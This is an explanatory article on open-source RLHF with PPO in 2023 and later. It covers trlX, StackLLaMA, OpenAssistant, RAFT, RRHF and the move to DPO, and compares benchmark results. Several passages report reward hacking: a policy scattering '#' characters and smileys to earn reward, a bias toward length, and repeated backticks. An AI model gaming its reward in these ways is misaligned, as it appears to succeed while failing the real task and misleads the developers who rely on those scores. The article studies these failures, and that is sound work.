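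The difference in training steps has the opposite effect. PPO ran for 9,000 steps, while SFT's single pass over at most 82,000 examples in batches of 64 took fewer than 1,300. A fairer test would run SFT with PPO's learning rate and frozen layers, then compare models that had moved equally far from the base model.

The scores may also exaggerate how much the model forgot. The two biggest losses were on TriviaQA and LAMBADA, where the model has to produce the exact answer or the last word of a passage. On the other four tests, which are multiple choice, the SFT model lost between 3% and 11% of its score. An assistant that has learned to open with a friendly sentence will fail a test that expects a bare name, even if it could give the right name. This would explain the larger losses on those two tests, but the paper doesn't check it.

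OpenAssistant's results show that SFT doesn't have to lower scores this much. Kilcher and colleagues report an average of 60.33 on seven standard tests for the base Pythia-12B, and 60.28 after SFT on their volunteers' conversations and other data. Those seven tests include the four multiple-choice ones in the table, on which trlX's SFT model fell from an average of 0.43 to 0.40. They don't include TriviaQA or LAMBADA, so OpenAssistant's model may have scored lower on those two after SFT.

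PPO alone also lowered some benchmark scores. At 20 billion parameters, it reduced LAMBADA from 0.720 to 0.618 and TriviaQA from 0.259 to 0.227. Plain PPO had also lowered some of InstructGPT's benchmark scores. The trlX models that skipped SFT scored higher on the reward model and kept most of their knowledge, but the trlX team didn't report human preferences for them, so it's unknown whether people found them more helpful.

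The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that, with this data and these settings, SFT caused most of the damage and PPO added little.

### Why a PPO model could fail to beat a smaller base model

The DPO team also tested a finished trlX assistant, with a much worse result. The model, *ppo_hh_pythia-6B*, is a Pythia trained with PPO on the HH data. It is hosted on a personal Hugging Face account, and the paper links to both the model and trlX's HH example. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that the team was "unable to find a prompt or sampling temperature" that made it better than the base Pythia-2.8B, which is less than half its size.

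GPT-4 judged this test by comparing answers to single-turn HH prompts with the replies that Anthropic's crowdworkers had preferred. The base model's prompt probably included two worked examples, since the paper describes that setup as its baseline for dialogue.

This result and trlX's win rates of at least 60% can both be true, mainly because the baselines differed. CarperAI compared PPO with SFT, while the DPO team compared it with a base model that had apparently been prompted with good examples. Suppose PPO beats the SFT model 60% of the time and the prompted base model beats the same SFT model 65% of the time. Under the formula used to train reward models, PPO would then beat the prompted base model only about 45% of the time.

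The numbers are invented, but the trlX team did find that a prompted model without fine-tuning was already fairly strong. SFT on the HH data may also have been an easy baseline to beat. *RRHF* (2023), which proposes a simpler alternative to PPO, reports that SFT on the preferred HH replies lowered the average reward of Alpaca, Stanford's fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, from −1.18 to −1.46. Alpaca was already an assistant and Pythia wasn't, so SFT may have affected Pythia differently.

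The two tests may not have involved the same model. The DPO paper appeared in May 2023, seven months before *trlX*, and the public checkpoint may have come from an earlier run than the model the annotators saw. The prompt format may also have affected the results, although the DPO team tried more than one.

The difference in judges is a weaker explanation. GPT-4 can disagree with people, but it judged PPO more favourably than they did in the summarisation test, so there is no obvious reason to expect a bias against PPO here.

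The DPO team had an interest in showing PPO's weaknesses, and it doesn't give the trlX model's win rate, so the model might have fallen just short of the base model or far behind it. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a win over an SFT model as proof that the whole pipeline was worth running, because a good prompt for the base model might have worked as well.

### OpenAssistant's mixed results on LLaMA-30B

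OpenAssistant's paper has the most direct published comparison between an SFT model and a PPO model that both started from LLaMA. The PPO model is RLHF-3, trained with trlX. An outside contributor ran the tests with the FastEval tool.

| Model | Seven standard tests | Vicuna Elo | OpenAI Evals | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B after SFT | 68.03 | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA-30B RLHF-3 | 68.51 | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
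| Falcon-40B after SFT on top-ranked conversations | 74.04 | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) | – | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

PPO helped clearly on only one of the four measures, the Elo rating, for which a language model compares answers from different models. A lead of $d$ points corresponds to an expected win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

RLHF-3's 89-point lead means it wins about 63% of the time, close to what trlX's annotators found for much smaller models. The two models scored nearly the same on the standard tests and OpenAI Evals.

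RLHF-3's score fell from 0.20 to 0.15 on HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write short programs that work. The benchmark has only 164 problems, so the drop is about eight problems and could be partly chance. RLHF training could also have made the model worse at coding, since the reward model scored conversational replies and never ran any code.

The Elo rating is somewhat suspect because it puts the Falcon model above ChatGPT, although ChatGPT scored more than three times as high on OpenAI Evals and eight times as high on HumanEval. Either the rating covers a narrow range of easy prompts, or the judge liked a style that the Falcon model had learned. That preference could also explain some of RLHF-3's gain. Kilcher and colleagues themselves suggest that automatic evaluations might be unsuitable for such models.

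They also say that many users found the RLHF models better at following instructions, but that the gains over SFT were smaller and less uniform than InstructGPT's. They attribute this to the preference data. OpenAI's contractors had ranked answers from OpenAI's own SFT model, whereas OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked messages written by other volunteers. During PPO, the reward model therefore had to score machine-written text, which it had hardly seen in training.

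StackLLaMA's reward model had the same mismatch. OpenAssistant planned to test the idea by collecting rankings of its own models' answers. Without that experiment, the idea remains a plausible guess, because OpenAssistant also differed from OpenAI in its base model, its annotators and probably its skill in tuning PPO.

### PPO as the method to beat on LLaMA-7B

Two papers from April 2023 trained LLaMA-7B with PPO to show that a simpler method worked as well or better. *RAFT* (2023) used Hugging Face's TRL library with LoRA, as StackLLaMA did, but on the HH data. *RRHF* followed trlX's settings, which CarperAI had chosen for a 6-billion-parameter model from another family.

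Both papers report the average reward before and after PPO. Their reward models differ, so the raw scores aren't comparable. Dividing each gain by the gap between the average scores of preferred and rejected replies in the HH data gives a rough common scale. That gap is 1.72 in RAFT and 0.24 in RRHF.

| Starting model | Settings | Reward before | Reward after PPO | Gain divided by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
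| LLaMA-7B after SFT | TRL with LoRA | 0.77 | 2.08 | 0.8 |
| LLaMA-7B, no fine-tuning | trlX | −1.89 | −1.62 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca-7B | trlX | −1.18 | −1.03 | 0.6 |
| Alpaca-7B after SFT on HH replies | trlX | −1.46 | −1.25 | 0.9 |

PPO raised the reward in all four runs, by roughly the difference in reward between a preferred and a rejected reply. This confirms that both codebases could optimise a reward on LLaMA-7B. It doesn't show that the replies improved that much, because the runs used the same reward model for training and scoring.

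The starting model mattered more than PPO in RRHF's experiments. After PPO, LLaMA-7B without fine-tuning still had a lower reward score than the average rejected reply. Its text also became much less natural, and its perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, roughly doubled from 21 to 43. Adding SFT and PPO to Alpaca took extra computing time and gave it a slightly lower reward score than the version its developers released.

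PPO also did worse than sampling four answers from the original Alpaca and keeping the one with the highest reward. In the RRHF team's test, this simple method averaged a reward of −0.97, compared with −1.03 for PPO. The DPO paper used the best of 128 answers as a rough stand-in for PPO on dialogue. RRHF's result suggests that this stand-in overstated how well PPO worked as people ran it in 2023, though careful tuning might have closed the gap.

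In both papers, people compared PPO with the new method but not with the SFT model. RRHF generates several answers to each prompt, scores them and trains the model to rank them in the order of their scores. When RRHF and PPO both started from Alpaca, RRHF won 27 comparisons, lost 25 and tied 48, so people had practically no overall preference.

RAFT also generates several answers per prompt, but keeps only the best-scoring ones and fine-tunes the model on those. Seven people compared its answers with PPO's on 100 prompts, and GPT-4 judged the same matches:

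| PPO's KL coefficient | Human judges: RAFT won / lost / tied | GPT-4: RAFT won / lost / tied |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66 / 14 / 20 | 65 / 32 / 3 |
| 0.05 | 44 / 32 / 24 | 69 / 28 / 3 |

Human judges preferred RAFT to the PPO model with the weaker penalty by a margin small enough to be chance, while GPT-4 rated RAFT clearly better. People therefore seem to have liked PPO better with the weaker penalty, but GPT-4's ratings did not show the same preference. The result is stronger evidence that the comparison is sensitive to PPO's settings than that either method is better.

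PPO doesn't always lengthen answers. In RAFT's experiment, the average length fell from 145 to 128 even though the reward rose. The PPO model was also slightly worse than the SFT model at predicting the preferred HH replies.

AlpacaFarm's model is still the better evidence that PPO improved LLaMA-7B over SFT, with a gain of almost 10 points in win rate, but its developers chose their stopping point carefully. The RAFT and RRHF teams were more like ordinary users of the open libraries, though they also had an incentive to report a weak PPO baseline, since it made their own methods look good.

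The RAFT team's working notes show that it put real effort into PPO. Elecfans' *RLHF实践中的框架使用与一些坑 (TRL, LMFlow)* (2023), a repost of those notes, describes several failed runs with KL coefficients of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, in which the reward either rose and then collapsed or hardly rose. The author then set the coefficient to 0 to see how far the policy would drift. KL estimates reached 500 to 600 late in training, and the author settled on a coefficient of 0.001. The RAFT paper's baselines used a different reward model and larger coefficients, including two of those that had failed in the notes.

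The tuned policy then began to scatter the "#" character through its replies. When the author penalised that, it repeated a smiley instead, and after a penalty for the smiley it switched to a winking one. The author considered both smileys rare enough to accept.

The notes also contain the team's only direct comparison of PPO and SFT, which used randomly chosen samples and gave no counts. The SFT model often failed to give the advice users asked for. PPO's replies were more polite and positive, with an occasional meaningless symbol, and RAFT's had more detail but could be wordy. According to Elecfans, the author thought that PPO and RAFT had both clearly changed the style of the replies, and that both had to some extent exploited the reward model's flaws to earn high rewards.

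## How the releases were received and used

Programmers welcomed the releases as working examples of RLHF when few companies beyond OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic used the method. Researchers were unsure whether PPO had improved the models, and by autumn 2023 many new open models used DPO instead.

### What people did with the code

In early 2023 it wasn't obvious that RLHF would matter much outside the largest laboratories, as Nathan Lambert, who had built up Hugging Face's RLHF team, recalls in *RLHF 201*, a Latent Space interview from early 2024. The press was more confident, and The Decoder's headline about StableVicuna referred to "ChatGPT's special sauce".

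On 18 April 2023, 13 days after StackLLaMA's release, a programmer with the username jackaduma created Alpaca-LoRA-RLHF-PyTorch. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, a catalogue of LLaMA-related software, describes it as a full pipeline for training Alpaca with LoRA and RLHF "on consumer hardware". The README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces in part, credits Hugging Face's TRL library.

The programmer never ran the reinforcement learning step. The code was basically fine, according to the README, but an Nvidia 2080 Ti ran out of memory when the reward model had to be loaded alongside the fine-tuned model. That card has 11 GB, and two 7-billion-parameter models need 14 GB even in StackLLaMA's 8-bit format, before counting any memory for training. The programmer also hit a bug while training the reward model and found the next day that Hugging Face had fixed it eight hours earlier. The last change to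 the project came on 28 April, ten days after the project began.

StackLLaMA also attracted people outside AI research. In an undated forum post titled *ai chatbot*, a user of Agilent's laboratory instruments had begun working through the StackLLaMA guide and asked whether anyone had tried training an assistant for the company's chromatography equipment. The user thought the forum would make a great dataset. This was a natural idea, since Hugging Face had shown how to turn a question-and-answer site into preference data, but the method requires several rated answers to each question.

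trlX also drew broad interest. Ecosyste.ms counts 4,647 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) and 477 forks (copies of the code). These figures are weak evidence of how many people trained a model with it.

### Doubts about what PPO had added

The releases were most useful to researchers as baselines and test material. The RAFT and RRHF papers compared their methods with PPO as run in TRL or with trlX's settings, and Microsoft researchers re-created StackLLaMA to reduce its memory use. Much of the criticism of open PPO was possible only because the code and data were public.

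The harshest criticism came in October 2023 from Singhal and colleagues, who started from Hugging Face's supervised model and found that a reward for length worked about as well as the learned reward. They concluded that this cast doubt on PPO's reported improvements on the datasets they studied. They also argued that win rates aren't enough to evaluate RLHF, since a model can win more comparisons without learning what its developers intended.

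The same team tried scaling the rewards, much as CarperAI and its collaborators had recommended. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting policy to standard PPO in only 46% of comparisons on Stack Exchange, 49% on WebGPT and 41% on RLCD. Advice from one open PPO project could therefore fail in another, though these results don't refute the trlX advice, because a different KL coefficient might have worked better with the scaled rewards.

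### Rewarded soups and the trade-off between rewards

Other researchers used the open tools to study questions that had little to do with reproducing ChatGPT. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) asked how to serve people who want different things from a model. For example, one reader may want a news summary to be complete, while another cares more about avoiding errors. The standard approach is to combine a reward for each preference in fixed proportions and train a policy on the result, but each new proportion requires another PPO run.

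Rame and colleagues instead trained one policy per reward and mixed the finished weights:

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_1 + \lambda\,\theta_2$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights of the two policies, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user can choose after training, so two PPO runs provide a range of models.

The team's connection to StackLLaMA was indirect. The team adapted its PPO code from an earlier Hugging Face post, *Fine-tuning 20B LLMs with RLHF on a 24GB consumer GPU*. All five people credited on StackLLaMA's original model card had worked on that post. The team also used Hugging Face's Stack Exchange preference dataset for one of its tasks. It did not use StackLLaMA's weights or reward model. Its policies started from LLaMA-7B, instruction-tuned on Alpaca's data, and both reward models for the Stack Exchange task came from OpenAssistant.

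The team kept most of Hugging Face's settings but halved the batch size to 128 to fit its GPUs. It used LoRA, with a KL coefficient of 0.2 for Stack Exchange and 0.05 for summaries. The language experiments had a budget of 4,000 GPU-hours, compared with 480 for StackLLaMA's final PPO run, though on different GPUs.

Averaging the weights of two neural networks can easily produce a useless model, because a network's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights. The team therefore tested whether, for each reward $R_k$,

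$$R_k(\theta_\lambda) \ge (1-\lambda)\,R_k(\theta_1) + \lambda\,R_k(\theta_2)$$

If one policy scores 3 on a reward and the other scores 1, an equal mixture of their weights must score at least 2. This condition held for the language tasks, including Stack Exchange. Rame and colleagues attribute this to the policies' shared starting model, which keeps their weights close together.

Mixing weights also did about as well as training policies on combined rewards, with far fewer training runs. For the two summarisation tasks, the team measured how far each method's range of models fell short of an ideal point, so lower scores are better. Mixing weights scored 0.367 on news, about 8% worse than the 0.340 for combined rewards, and 1.176 on Reddit posts, about 1% better than the 1.186 for combined rewards.

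The effect is visible in the team's summaries of a news story about vigilantes hunting supposed vampires in Malawi. The policy trained for completeness mentioned the killings, the UN and the US embassy, but reached the length limit mid-sentence. The one trained for factual accuracy produced only nine words, about violence, panic and death. A mixture at λ = 0.6 covered the killings, arrests and no-go zones in one complete sentence.

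This is good evidence that policies trained with open PPO code can be combined with little compute. It doesn't show that PPO made them more useful, because the scores came from the same reward models used to train them. The answers were also only 16 to 32 tokens long, which is too short to answer most technical questions properly. Answers in Singhal and colleagues' Stack Exchange data averaged 236 tokens.

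### The move to DPO

DPO removes the reward model, the rollouts and the value function from the pipeline. Only the policy and the reference model remain.

The loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right)$$

where $y_c$ is the preferred answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. This is the loss for training a reward model, with each score replaced by β times a log ratio. Suppose the policy's log-probability is 4 higher than the reference model's for the preferred answer and 6 lower for the rejected one. At β = 0.1, the difference is 0.1 × 10 = 1, which means a predicted preference of 73% and a loss of 0.31.

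DPO needs only the policy and a reference model. By Hugging Face's memory estimate for StackLLaMA, these take 84 GB without LoRA for a 7-billion-parameter policy, half of the 168 GB for PPO's four networks. DPO also avoids some of the failures that open groups had with PPO. The policy isn't rewarded for text it generates, so it can't learn to repeat backticks for a higher score, and DPO has no sampled KL penalty that could turn negative. The policy can still learn biases in the preference pairs, such as a preference for longer answers. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a policy trained only on existing answers may also explore too little.

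Preference pairs collected for a reward model can be used unchanged for DPO, so Hugging Face's guide *Fine-tune Llama 2 with DPO*, apparently published in August 2023, reused the Stack Exchange data from StackLLaMA. An automated summary, *Hugging Face introduces DPO for fine-tuning Llama 2 models*, describes the method as more efficient and stable than traditional reinforcement learning. Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* (30 August 2023) also discussed DPO, after calling RLHF "a little complex, and very data-greedy". Argilla makes data-labelling software, so it had no obvious reason to steer people away from RLHF by exaggerating how much data it needs.

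Large companies were reaching a different conclusion about reinforcement learning. Meta's Llama 2 paper, which Lambert quotes in the Latent Space interview, says that reinforcement learning had seemed "a somewhat shadowy field" to language researchers but proved highly effective. Lambert thought that any major company without an RLHF team was realising it needed one, while open groups had little work at that scale. Cost was therefore probably a large part of DPO's appeal. Latent Space calls DPO the "GPU Poor" version of RLHF and lists Mistral-Instruct, Intel's Neural Chat and StableLM Zephyr among the models that used it. StableLM Zephyr came from Stability AI, which had supported StableVicuna.

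### PPO and DPO on the same data

In mid-2024 Lambert wrote in an *RLHF roundup* in his newsletter, Interconnects, that a new set of PPO models was the first decent one in quite a while, "since maybe Stable Vicuna", to come near the state of the art. He presumably meant models from the open research community, since Meta had released the weights of its RLHF-trained Llama 2 chat models in 2023. He was also praising his own team's work, as he co-wrote *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, which describes the new models.

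The paper by Ivison and colleagues is still the best evidence on whether PPO itself caused the weak early results. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, and trained it with DPO and PPO on the same preference data, using at most 60,908 examples per dataset. They tested the models on 11 benchmarks, where Tülu 2 13B averaged 56.8 before this training.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's gain over the supervised model |
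|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.5 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | −0.9 |
| HH data | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +1.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +5.4 |

PPO outperformed DPO on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points. The lead on the HH data is too small to mean much, but the overall pattern is evidence against PPO being inherently worse than DPO. PPO did best on coding, where it led by an average of 2.9 points, and worst on truthfulness, where it trailed by 2.5. With Stack Exchange data, PPO raised the coding score from 45.1 to 46.4, while DPO lowered it to 42.4.

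The choice of data mattered much more than the choice between PPO and DPO. With PPO, switching from Stack Exchange to UltraFeedback added 4.9 points, seven times PPO's average advantage over DPO. UltraFeedback consists of machine-written answers with separate ratings for several aspects of quality. The quantity of data also mattered. DPO with 500,000 Stack Exchange pairs averaged 57.8, more than PPO with 60,908 pairs.

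StackLLaMA and the trlX assistants relied on the two kinds of data that gave gains of only 0.5 and 1.1 points in these tests. This suggests that better PPO training alone might not have helped them much on general benchmarks. The comparison isn't exact, because Tülu 2 was a stronger starting model than those the 2023 projects used, and none of the 11 benchmarks measures how well a model answers Stack Exchange questions.

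The study doesn't show whether the early software worked well, since the team wrote its own PPO code instead of using TRL or trlX. Interconnects reports that some of Lambert's prominent friends in the field considered the open tools for large-scale RLHF "largely broken". This is second-hand, but Lambert had helped build TRL and had little reason to repeat the complaint if he thought it unfair. He had also heard privately that PPO could beat DPO by well over 5% on average, a much larger gain than his team found. Those claims didn't come with a common set of tests, so it's unclear how much of the difference was due to better training.

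Two other changes that the team had often heard recommended helped little. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on GSM, a test of school mathematics, from 53% to 58%, but raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Adding more reasoning prompts didn't reliably help. Better data and new code had not eliminated the wordiness seen in 2023. Lambert found the PPO models "extremely yappy and a little unhinged" despite their high scores on AlpacaEval, an automatic comparison of chatbots.

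### The state of the code in 2026

TRL still supports PPO, but the trainer is now in the library's experimental section, which suggests that Hugging Face no longer treats it as a core feature. According to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the new version follows *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, a study of summarisation. The trainer's default answer length of 53 tokens reflects that origin and is too short for most chatbot replies.

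TRL's new trainer lacks the adaptive KL controller available in both its earlier trainer and OpenAI's 2019 code. Users instead set a fixed coefficient, β, which is 0.05 by default. A negative KL estimate can therefore no longer weaken the penalty by lowering β, but users have to find a suitable value themselves. The trainer uses the k1 estimate by default and offers k3 as an alternative that "appears to be a strictly better estimator". Choosing k3 is risky here because TRL subtracts the estimate from the reward, and k3 caused training to collapse in later experiments when used this way.

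Hugging Face also recommends subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any answer that doesn't finish with an end token, much like the fixed penalty in OpenAI's 2019 code. This encourages the policy to complete its answers within the length limit without interfering with the sampling.

This time Hugging Face published a comparison with the supervised model, which it had never done for StackLLaMA. It trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries, using a million generated answers. GPT-4o mini chose the PPO model's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the supervised model's. This is good evidence that the rewritten trainer works for summarisation, but weaker evidence that it works for chatbots. The margin may also be inflated, since GPT-4's ratings had exaggerated PPO's lead over a supervised summariser in the DPO team's earlier test.

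CarperAI's trlX appears to be abandoned. Ecosyste.ms shows 99 open issues and no new code for more than two years, though CarperAI still lists PPO and ILQL as supported and gives no notice that development has ended. The installation instructions still use a version of PyTorch built for CUDA 11.8, Nvidia software from 2022. Anyone who wants to rerun the original experiments will probably need to recreate an old software environment.

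ColossalChat's status is less clear. HPC-AI Tech has moved on to other models and evidently no longer prioritizes Coati, but it may still maintain parts of the training code.
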